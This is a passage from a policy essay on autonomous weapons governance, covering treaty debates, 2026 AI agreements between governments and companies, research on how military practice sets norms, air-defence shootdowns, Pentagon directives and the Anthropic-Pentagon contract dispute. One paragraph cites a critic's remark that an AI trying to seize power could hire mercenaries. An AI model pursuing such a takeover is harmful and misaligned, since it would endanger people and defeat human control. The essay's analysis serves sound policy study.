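The same reader also doubted that governments could write a clear rule. As the reader understood it, Aguirre saw a ban on autonomous weapons as similar to a country with no drug laws first banning the sale of poison, which everyone can support, and working out the rules for other medicines later. The reader thought a rule on autonomous weapons would be more like ordering social networks not to show fake news, which sounds simple even though fake news is hard to define.

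Aguirre agreed that drawing the line would be hard, but said that experts who sat down together had come up with plenty of ideas. His essay cites recommendations from technical experts who disagreed widely about the weapons. Both he and his opponent were partly right, because the CCW parties did agree on a text defining the weapons, in September 2026, but took far longer than a ban on selling poison should take.

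### Goodwill and trust

The reader worried more that a useless treaty would use up goodwill. If AI companies' first experience of international regulation was a costly and pointless rule about military software, they would expect more of the same and resist later rules that mattered. The reader wanted campaigners to produce a workable proposal before they started.

Aguirre expected one agreement to create habits and procedures that would make the next one easier, and he saw no reason to think goodwill was in fixed supply. He acknowledged that governments might instead have limited political capital, as a party in a legislature does. If he had to choose, he said, he would prefer a treaty on powerful AI to one on weapons.

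Their disagreement can be put in a simple formula. Let *s* be the chance that a campaign produces a weapons treaty, *g* the amount by which success raises the chance of a good agreement on advanced AI, and *h* the amount by which failure lowers it. If both *g* and *h* are positive, the campaign helps on average when

*s* > *h*/(*g* + *h*).

If success would add 10 percentage points and failure would subtract 2, the campaign needs only a 17% chance of success to help on balance. If failure would subtract as much as success would add, it needs more than 50%. But if even a successful treaty would use up goodwill, *g*, the effect of success, is negative, and the campaign does harm whatever its chances. Nobody has measured *g*, and the two sides disagree about whether it is positive or negative.

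Another LessWrong reader, who thought most regulation does more harm than good, objected that campaigners could lose the trust they would need later. The reader argued that people who want strict laws on advanced AI must first show that they can tell a good law from a bad one, and that an ill-judged campaign about weapons would suggest they cannot. The reader complained that the Future of Life Institute had offered dramatic videos and strong rhetoric, with little analysis of how a treaty might go wrong.

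Aguirre answered that without a treaty, every army will set its own policy on using these weapons. He cited the Biological Weapons Convention and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty as agreements that had made the world safer and left the affected industries healthy. The reader replied that the space treaty had discouraged investment by making it nearly impossible to own property on the Moon or an asteroid. When a defender of the treaty blamed governments for not updating it, the reader said that anyone could have predicted that failure, so it should count against the treaty.

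That last point applies strongly to AI, where a definition can go out of date within a year or two. It is a stronger argument for treaties that members can easily amend than for having no treaty, since countries can amend a treaty, add a protocol or leave.

Some evidence suggests that campaigners can be dramatic and still keep the respect of experts. Scharre criticised the institute's 2017 film "Slaughterbots", which shows tiny drones murdering students and politicians. In IEEE Spectrum's *Debating slaughterbots*, he thanked Aguirre and three colleagues for a thorough reply and welcomed the exchange. But Scharre already took the subject seriously, so he is not the kind of person whose trust the reader feared losing.

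AI developers do not seem to have turned against international rules either. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on ways to deliberately slow AI development. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in his newsletter that the signers included chief scientists and company founders. This is weak evidence against the worry about goodwill, because no weapons treaty has yet placed any burden on these companies.

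### How the American and Chinese dialogue came about

The agreements that governments and companies made in 2026 are a partial test of Aguirre's claim. If weapons talks prepare negotiators for later agreements, some of what they learned in those talks should be useful in these.

The most important one for his argument is between the United States and China. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, reports that the announcement followed weeks of calls for stricter regulation from prominent people in technology and politics. Its headline compares the channel to a nuclear hotline.

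The US-China channel for AI incidents owed much to trade diplomacy. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), Treasury Secretary Bessent focused on it in meetings with Chinese officials before the summit. The same package covered tariff relief on $30 billion of goods in each direction, barriers to farm trade, and rare earth shortages. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* describes the AI dialogue as part of an eight-point consensus between the two countries.

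The agreement is modest. The White House gave no date for opening the channel, and InfoCom notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share. The American text calls the subject "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for all AI, while the Chinese text calls it AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November.

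Trump did not present the talks as a step towards limits. Before the summit, he wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi, by contrast, spoke of keeping AI under human control.

This sequence counts against the strongest version of Aguirre's claim. The two leading AI powers agreed to talk about AI risk two months before the CCW conference, without first practising on a weapons treaty. But Aguirre was mainly concerned with agreements to stop doing something, which are much harder to reach than agreements to talk.

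The dialogue looks more like what Founders Pledge had recommended. In the summary of its report on military AI, Founders Pledge advised donors to focus on the countries most likely to build the weapons, possibly starting with talks between two of them, rather than trying to include every country. It judged a formal treaty less achievable. The incident channel also resembles the agreement on autonomous incidents that Horowitz proposed. These similarities do not prove that either proposal influenced the negotiators, because crisis channels are an older idea that Washington and Moscow had already used when they set up their hotline in 1963.

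### The White House accord, the Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

Other agreements included companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

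On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, but the United States and China did not. The call contains no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

Britain's plan is more ambitious but still only a proposal. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact's aims include human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

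| Agreement | Who takes part | Main content | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and channel | Two governments | Talks on risks and benefits; contact after incidents | Political agreement |
| White House accord | US government and AI companies | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Voluntary |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate"; shared alerts | Voluntary |
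| Manchester Compact | G20 countries, if Britain succeeds | Human oversight, disclosure and independent checks | Undecided |
| CCW decision on autonomous weapons | 128 parties | Work on an instrument until 2028 | Undecided |

### What the weapons talks could have contributed

The closest match between the weapons talks and the debate over advanced AI is the phrase "human control", but it means different things in each. It has been a central idea in the Geneva talks for years, and there it mostly means that a person understands and decides on a particular use of force. Xi and Burnham have both used the phrase about AI in general, and Burnham was worried about AI that improves itself without human direction. A rule that an officer must approve each strike would not settle how closely a company should supervise a model that helps to design its successor.

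Some of the same people and governments are also involved in both efforts. France backs the two-tier approach to weapons, and the Paris Call is named after its capital. In October 2023, Guterres and the president of the ICRC asked states to negotiate a weapons treaty by 2026. On 23 November 2026, two days after the Geneva conference had put off a decision on the treaty's legal form, Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, Al Jazeera reported. The Future of Life Institute's weapons campaign and its AI pause campaign share an argument. In *All of aaguirre's Comments + Replies*, a collection of forum comments, Aguirre explains that the institute called for a pause because of an out-of-control race, not any particular AI capability.

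The weapons talks have trained diplomats. Future of Life Institute's *AWS Guide for Diplomats* (2024) lists 2023 meetings in Luxembourg and Manila, a declaration by Caribbean states, and the first General Assembly resolution on the subject, which passed by 164 votes to 5. ICRC's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a blog post, also cites calls for a binding treaty from Latin American and West African states. Many of these diplomats, however, represent countries with no leading AI company, so they would have a large role in a UN treaty on AI but a small one in an agreement between the United States and China.

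These AI agreements differ from a weapons ban most in their methods. The White House accord relies on company safety teams and auditors, and the Paris Call relies on outside testing and alerts. These methods resemble the safety practices of banks and airlines more than a prohibition on a weapon. If future AI agreements take this form, the part of a two-tier treaty that regulates permitted weapons, for example by requiring tests and accident reports, would be more useful practice than the part that bans others.

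### What thirteen years without a treaty suggests

The CCW parties agreed in late 2013 to begin discussing autonomous weapons. Thirteen years later, they have a mandate to write an instrument but have not settled its legal form. A sceptic might conclude that states will never accept binding limits on important uses of AI.

How far the delay supports that conclusion depends on how likely the talks were to stall anyway. Suppose someone in 2013 saw a 50% chance that the major AI powers would accept binding limits on advanced AI. If the powers were unwilling, the weapons talks had, say, a 95% chance of producing no treaty. If they were willing, the talks might still have failed 60% of the time, because any one party could block them and weapons are a different subject. After the failure, that person's estimate that the powers are willing would fall from 50% to about 39%.

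The delay would be a worse sign if no single state had been able to block a treaty. If willing powers would then have failed to agree only 20% of the time, the same delay would have lowered the estimate to 17%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why failure under a consensus rule, which lets any one state block a treaty, is only a fairly mild warning.

Diplomats mainly blamed Russia for obstructing the November conference. But no Russian company is among the leaders in advanced AI, so the United States and China could agree on limits without Russia. The American position is more worrying for a later AI agreement. The United States opposes binding rules on weapons because it is competing with China, and that reason would apply even more strongly to advanced AI.

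The talks also show that a group that argues first about legal form can spend years without settling which conduct it wants to prevent. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026), Blanchard, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argued that the talks had reached an impasse over whether to write a binding treaty at all, and called for a more nuanced approach than that choice allows. The AI agreements of 2026 avoided this problem by not being binding, which made them quick to conclude but also easy to abandon.

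Delay would do more harm in talks on advanced AI than in talks on autonomous weapons. When the weapons talks began, few armies had much to lose from a ban, and companies had not yet invented the kind of AI model that now leads the field. AI talks that lasted as long would probably produce rules for systems that nobody used any more.

### Where supporters of AI limits would start now

Many current proposals address AI directly. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a paper that Clark quotes in his newsletter, urges governments to start tracking AI hardware internationally soon, because waiting will make it harder. The company employees who signed the July 2026 statement asked for "technical and governance tools" to control the pace of automated AI development. U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced an outright ban on superintelligence,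 according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI 185 preference cascade*.

Some people still argue that a weapons ban should come first. In one online discussion, a writer reasoned that the first step towards AI that helps people is AI that does not kill them, so governments should start by banning machines designed to kill. A critic replied that an AI trying to seize power could hire mercenaries. The critic granted that autonomous weapons would help such an AI, but said they were neither necessary nor sufficient for a takeover, so it was far from obvious that banning them should be the first step.

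The critic is right that a weapons ban would not prevent such a takeover, but negotiating one could still be useful practice for later agreements on advanced AI. Timing is a stronger objection. The CCW experts have until the end of 2028 to finish their work, and states would then still have to negotiate any remaining differences, sign and ratify. That is too late for governments that want limits on advanced AI sooner. Even without a weapons treaty, they could still use what they have already learned from the talks about definitions, consensus rules and the harm from delay.

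The value of a weapons ban as a precedent also depends on which AI agreement someone wants. Bogosian objected in 2020 that "we don't want to lay the groundwork for a ban on AGI", and hoped instead for standards that would make advanced AI safe. A treaty that prohibited a whole class of AI system would be an encouraging example for supporters of the Sanders and Casar bill. Supporters of audits and testing would learn more from rules that let armies keep some autonomous weapons but required proof that people could control them.

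## How the use of autonomous weapons sets rules without a treaty

While diplomats in Geneva discussed what to prohibit, armies kept building and using weapons with more automatic functions, and each use set a precedent for other armies. The political scientists Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue that such precedents can turn into rules. If they are right, armies may have largely settled which uses are acceptable before states agree on a treaty.

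### From habit to standard

A norm is a shared expectation of what conduct is acceptable, whether or not anyone has written it into law. Researchers mostly study norms that people debate in public, such as human rights. Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, argue that norms also grow out of what organisations do every day. The process has three steps:

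1. An army adopts a practice because it solves a problem. Missiles arrive too fast for people to react, for example, so the army lets software fire.
2. Crews train on the system, manuals describe it and other armies buy it. Repetition makes the practice look normal.
3. People judge later weapons by it. An officer who wants a drone that gives its operator ten seconds to object can point out that air defences have long given less.

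Bode and Huelss distinguish fundamental norms, which concern what is morally right, from procedural norms, which concern what works. An army's procedural norms include speed, obedience and survival. These norms look technical, so few outsiders argue about them, but they can determine what a moral rule means in practice. For example, everyone may agree that people must control the use of force, while engineers and training officers decide how much control people have.

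The main precedent Bode and Huelss cite is the American campaign of drone strikes against suspected terrorists. Critics said many of the strikes broke international law, but the strikes put no American troops at risk, and 75% of American voters approved of them in a 2013 poll. Bode and Huelss think the earlier standard will be difficult to restore because other states can now claim the same freedom.

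A norm set by the use of autonomous weapons does not need any government's agreement. Courts could not enforce it, however, because it is not customary law, which requires widespread practice by states that believe the law demands or permits that practice.

Practice can also favour restraint. Bode and Huelss acknowledged, as Horowitz does, that armies dislike giving up control, and noted that the US armed forces had cancelled several autonomous weapons programmes after spending heavily on them. They still expected the military advantages to outweigh this reluctance, and thought that once one state had autonomous weapons, others would feel pressure to follow.

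### Air-defence crews with less to do

Bode and fellow political scientist Tom Watts later tested the idea on air defences. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues 28 systems that at least 60 states have operated, from short-range guns such as the Phalanx to ballistic missile defences. It records how upgrades changed each system's automatic functions and, where possible, how fast the system reacts and how many targets it can track. Bode and Watts support a treaty and published the study with the campaign group Drone Wars UK.

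They found that operators had gone from controlling these systems to supervising them. This happened through many small upgrades, none of which looked like a decision to hand over control. Several short-range systems, including the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir, take about six seconds from detecting a target to firing at it in automatic mode. An operator can still stop the attack, but has hardly any time to decide whether to.

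The Patriot's history shows how such a practice can become normal. Software upgrades in the late 1980s let it attack ballistic missiles, which move too fast for a person to direct each step, so crews used it in automatic mode. After the 1991 Gulf War, official figures credited it with destroying 79% of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel, but a congressional report put its success rate below 9%. Partly because of the official figures, which were probably wrong, the US Army came to trust the automatic mode so much that it gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. The officer who decided to fire on the British Tornado in 2003 was 22 and had just finished training.

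American law was supposed to prevent this. Since 1987 it has required an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" before a missile defence system uses lethal force, but nobody defined the phrase. John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for many years, wrote that a "warm body" at the control station was enough to meet the requirement.

Even opponents of autonomous weapons have accepted some existing air defence systems. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control". This is Bode and Watts' best evidence for the third step, in which people judge what is acceptable by what already exists. But the campaign also had reasons other than habit, since these systems fire at munitions and work within tight limits.

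### Four sets of mistaken shootdowns

Bode and Watts also studied well-known cases in which air defences killed people by mistake.

| Case | Deaths | Time to decide | What went wrong | Who or what chose the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, shot down by the USS Vincennes, 1988 | 290 | About four minutes | The crew took a climbing airliner for a descending fighter | People |
| Two allied jets, shot down by Patriot batteries, 2003 | 3 | About a minute for the first | The software took the first jet for a missile, and the crew trusted it | Software, with crew acceptance |
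| Malaysia Airlines 17, shot down by a Buk launcher, 2014 | 298 | Unknown | The launcher was working without its usual radar and command support | Unclear |
| Ukraine International 752, shot down by an Iranian Tor launcher, 2020 | 176 | About ten seconds | By Iran's account, the operator took the airliner for a cruise missile and could not reach commanders | Probably people |

These cases show that a human decision can be poor protection, but they are weaker evidence that automation was to blame. The Vincennes' computer correctly showed the airliner climbing, though it also caused confusion by giving the airliner a new track number and assigning the old one to another aircraft. A nearby frigate with a less automated system received the same radar data, and its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a warplane. Only the Patriot shootdowns clearly involved crews that trusted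 the software too much.

Because Bode and Watts chose cases that ended in disaster, their cases cannot show how often crews reject a bad recommendation. Their catalogue also relies on public sources, including manufacturers' marketing. A system that can fire automatically may rarely do so, and this is hard to check from public sources because armies keep their rules of engagement secret.

The 60 countries with similar practices all faced fast missiles and could have reached the same solution independently, so the similarity does not prove that a norm has spread. The case for a norm would be stronger if armies accepted the same minimal human approval where speed did not require it, as in an attack on a lorry or an infantryman.

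### Drones that finish the attack

Jamming is the usual reason for automating drones in Ukraine. On some drones, a pilot marks a target on the video feed, and software follows it and completes the attack if the radio link fails. Because a person has still chosen the target, such a drone is not an autonomous weapon under the usual definition, and American policy classifies it as semi-autonomous.

But the remaining steps are small. Software could suggest a target for the pilot to approve, or pick another vehicle if the first one disappeared. Bode and Huelss point out that only target selection separates the two American categories, and that some critics see no real difference between them. Loitering munitions, which circle until they find something to attack, are also close to the boundary. According to *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, armies usually require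 a person's approval before these weapons attack, but some of the weapons appear able to attack without it.

Ukraine's use of AI-enabled weapons has already influenced American policy. In War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), a former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the US directive on autonomous weapons in 2023 gives the war as one reason for the update. The war had shown that AI-enabled weapons were useful, and that they were necessary when jamming disrupts remote control.

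This fits the process that Bode and Huelss describe, but other armies may simply expect to face jamming too. A clearer sign of a new norm would be an army that had reliable radio links and plenty of time but still let software choose targets because Ukraine had made this acceptable. Many Ukrainian drones attack along a front that most civilians have left, so an army that copied the practice in a city would put more civilians at risk.

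### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The American rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 as the first national policy on autonomous weapons. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review some autonomous weapons two extra times, once before formal development and again before use. As the former official explains in War on the Rocks, the directive does not ban any weapon, require a human in the loop, or restrict research or prototypes.

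Many people inside the Pentagon mistakenly believed that the directive banned autonomous weapons, and the former official complains that this slowed development. In 2013 Human Rights Watch mistakenly called the directive a moratorium, partly because it expired after ten years, which was routine for such documents. For a time, belief in a ban that did not exist restrained the world's most powerful armed forces. This is good evidence that norms can form without a treaty, and that they can favour human control. But such a norm is fragile, because an official can weaken it by explaining what the directive says.

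The directive is now under revision. In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to reflect AI's growing capabilities, according to Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). He also called for AI systems that respect the chain of command. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA* reports that he gave the Pentagon 90 days. In July, Tan argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) for updating the directive's definitions without replacing them.

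The Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, and Bloomberg later obtained a copy. The doctrine describes an expected shift from current systems, in which "a human initiates actions", to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and progress by adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

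A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is consistent with the doctrine, which describes the future. But the doctrine supports Bode and Huelss' claim that armies can change the standard without public debate. It also extends the air-defence operator's supervisory role to targeting in general, where there is often more time to decide.

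### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. His memo sets a target date of 1 October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the command is still only a plan. The president can create it under existing law, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and the budget powers Hegseth wants may need new legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar command with its own budget line, career paths and authority to test equipment.

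The next day, the army's acting secretary ordered a separate command for autonomous systems and told officials to prioritize fielding several types by fiscal year 2028, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026). The types include artillery, combat vehicles, supply boats and machines that clear minefields. Many of these would not be autonomous weapons. Even with an armed vehicle that drives itself, a person might still decide whether to fire.

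New organisations can make a practice harder to abandon because they create jobs, budgets and suppliers that depend on it, and officers who have spent ten years in the field will tend to defend it. But a single command with authority over testing could also hold every service to one demanding standard. Which effect is stronger will depend on whether the command's leaders gain more from fielding weapons quickly or from preventing failures.

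### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In its contract with the Pentagon, the AI company Anthropic barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon replied that once it acquires a technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose, and that suppliers should not dictate how.

Negotiations failed. On 27 February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label meant to guard against sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and two courts have since reached different results.

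On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled largely for Anthropic. She called the designation "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, she also found that officials had given Anthropic no chance to respond and had misunderstood how its technology works.

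On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different rule. The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the rule depends on what a company does, not why. Because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company might block work the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by the contract. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the ruling "completely validates the Department's position". ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it "respectfully disagrees" and was considering further review. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but does not exclude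 Anthropic from the rest of the government.

The underlying dispute was over who decides whether weapons should attack without human approval. Neither court ruled on whether they should. A democratic argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters can remove a president but not a company's managers. Anthropic holds that a supplier may refuse to sell its product for uses it considers unsafe.

No law specifically prohibits autonomous weapons, so a contract that allows "any lawful purpose" permits them if they comply with the general laws of war. If the United States joined a ban, the same phrase would exclude the prohibited weapons, and suppliers would not have to negotiate that exclusion in each contract.

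### Setting standards without a ban

Sceptics of a ban can accept most of what Bode and Huelss say about how practice makes rules, and conclude that good practice can make good rules. An army that tests its weapons in realistic conditions, trains operators to doubt them and publishes its methods gives other armies a better example to copy. Bogosian hoped for this when he argued that military AI was a good place to develop safety standards.

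Three kinds of voluntary or existing rule could help:

- *Testing standards.* Armies could agree on how often a weapon may misidentify a target, and test it against jamming and deception as well as in good conditions.
- *Legal reviews.* A 1977 treaty on the laws of war already requires its members to check whether each new weapon is lawful. The United States has not joined it but conducts similar reviews.
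- *Political declarations.* The United States launched its declaration on responsible military use of AI in 2023, and dozens of states have endorsed it. It asks them to test their systems, train operators and be able to switch off a system that misbehaves.

These rules can reach states that would reject a treaty, and governments can update them as technology changes. Armed forces also sometimes correct themselves, as the American experience shows. The navy redesigned its displays as a result of a seven-year research project that followed the Vincennes disaster. After the Patriot shootdowns, new rules required crews to get specific permission from an air force authority before firing.

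Some sceptics add that a fight over a total ban delays such work. A government that fears a ban has a reason to hide how automated its weapons are, or to define autonomy so narrowly that none of its weapons count as autonomous. In 2017 Britain defined an autonomous system as one that can understand "higher-level intent and direction". Bode and Huelss suggest that this definition avoids addressing the problems of weapons that armies could field soon. Diplomats arguing about a treaty's legal form also have less time to agree on tests.

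There is little direct evidence, however, that the push for a treaty has delayed other standards. The United States issued its declaration and updated its directive in 2023, while campaigners were pressing for a treaty. Treaties and other standards also need much of the same technical work, because a two-tier treaty would have to specify tests for the weapons it allowed. A campaign for a total ban is more likely to cause delay, because its supporters have less reason to write standards for weapons they want to abolish.

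### Why campaigners distrust voluntary rules

Campaigners answer that voluntary rules follow what armies already want. The American directive largely fits this description. Its extra reviews use a checklist based on existing rules, senior officials can waive some of its restrictions, and nobody has defined "appropriate" human judgement. When the government decided that AI had changed the situation, it ordered a new version within three months. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy lists testing among the obstacles to remove, which shows that standards can also weaken.

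Congress could make some of these rules harder to change by putting them in a statute, which a later Congress could rewrite but an administration could not. A Senate committee approved provisions on military AI and autonomous weapons in the summer of 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

But a binding law can still fail if its wording is vague. An act of Congress required an "affirmative human decision", and the army met that requirement with an operator who could barely follow what the Patriot was doing. A treaty that demanded "meaningful human control" without defining it could fail in the same way.

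Bode and Watts therefore want a treaty to specify that operators must understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the situation around them, and be able to question the system's choice. A voluntary standard could include the same conditions. At first, the wording may matter as much as whether the rule is binding, but a binding rule would be harder to drop when a war made it inconvenient.

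### Whether early practice is hard to reverse

The case for acting soon depends on early practice being hard to undo. A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose an army gains *b* by letting software choose targets, but suffers criticism and lost cooperation worth *c* times *r*, where *r* is the share of other armies that refuse to do so. It adopts the practice if

*b* > *cr*.

Let *b* be 4 and *c* be 10. If 70% of other armies refuse, an army that adopts the practice loses 7 and gains 4, so it does better to hold back. If only 30% refuse, the loss falls to 3 and the remaining armies adopt it too. Once every army has adopted it, the loss is zero. Even if better radio links then reduced the gain to 1, no army would have a reason to stop on its own, though a large enough group could make the others follow by stopping together. The model leaves out pressure to match a rival's weapons,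 which would make reversal even harder.

Several kinds of evidence would show that use is setting rules. Armies might keep letting software choose targets after the original reason for it had gone, for example on drones with reliable cable links. They might not give operators a larger role after a fatal mistake. Governments might also defend new weapons by pointing to what other states already do.

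The new Patriot rules gave people a larger role after only three deaths, which suggests that practice can be reversed. But Hawley wrote that the decision "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for a crew to wait for permission. An army may not accept losing that defense when an enemy is firing many missiles.

Bode and Huelss (2017) cite submarine warfare as a case in which practice undermined agreed rules. Under the older rules, a warship had to get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this lost its main protection, and in 1917 Germany began sinking ships without warning across a wide area around its enemies' coasts. Governments restated the old rule in a 1930 treaty and again in a 1936 protocol, which Germany joined. The rule failed again in the Second World War, when Germany returned to sinking ships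 without warning and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

The judges at Nuremberg found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the rules on submarine warfare, but they did not base his sentence on those breaches, partly because the British and American navies had also sunk ships without warning. Other states' conduct affected how the court treated a breach of written law, as Bode and Huelss would expect.

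By 1918, poison gas was at least as well established as unrestricted submarine warfare, yet the main armies in Europe did not use it against each other in the Second World War. They feared retaliation and could fight without gas, whereas submarines lost much of their value if they obeyed the old rules.

The comparison suggests that whether a practice lasts depends more on its military usefulness than on habit. Automatic fire against incoming missiles is useful enough that armies will almost certainly keep it. Letting software choose which soldier to attack is a newer practice, and an army that can still reach its drones by radio or cable would lose much less by giving it up.
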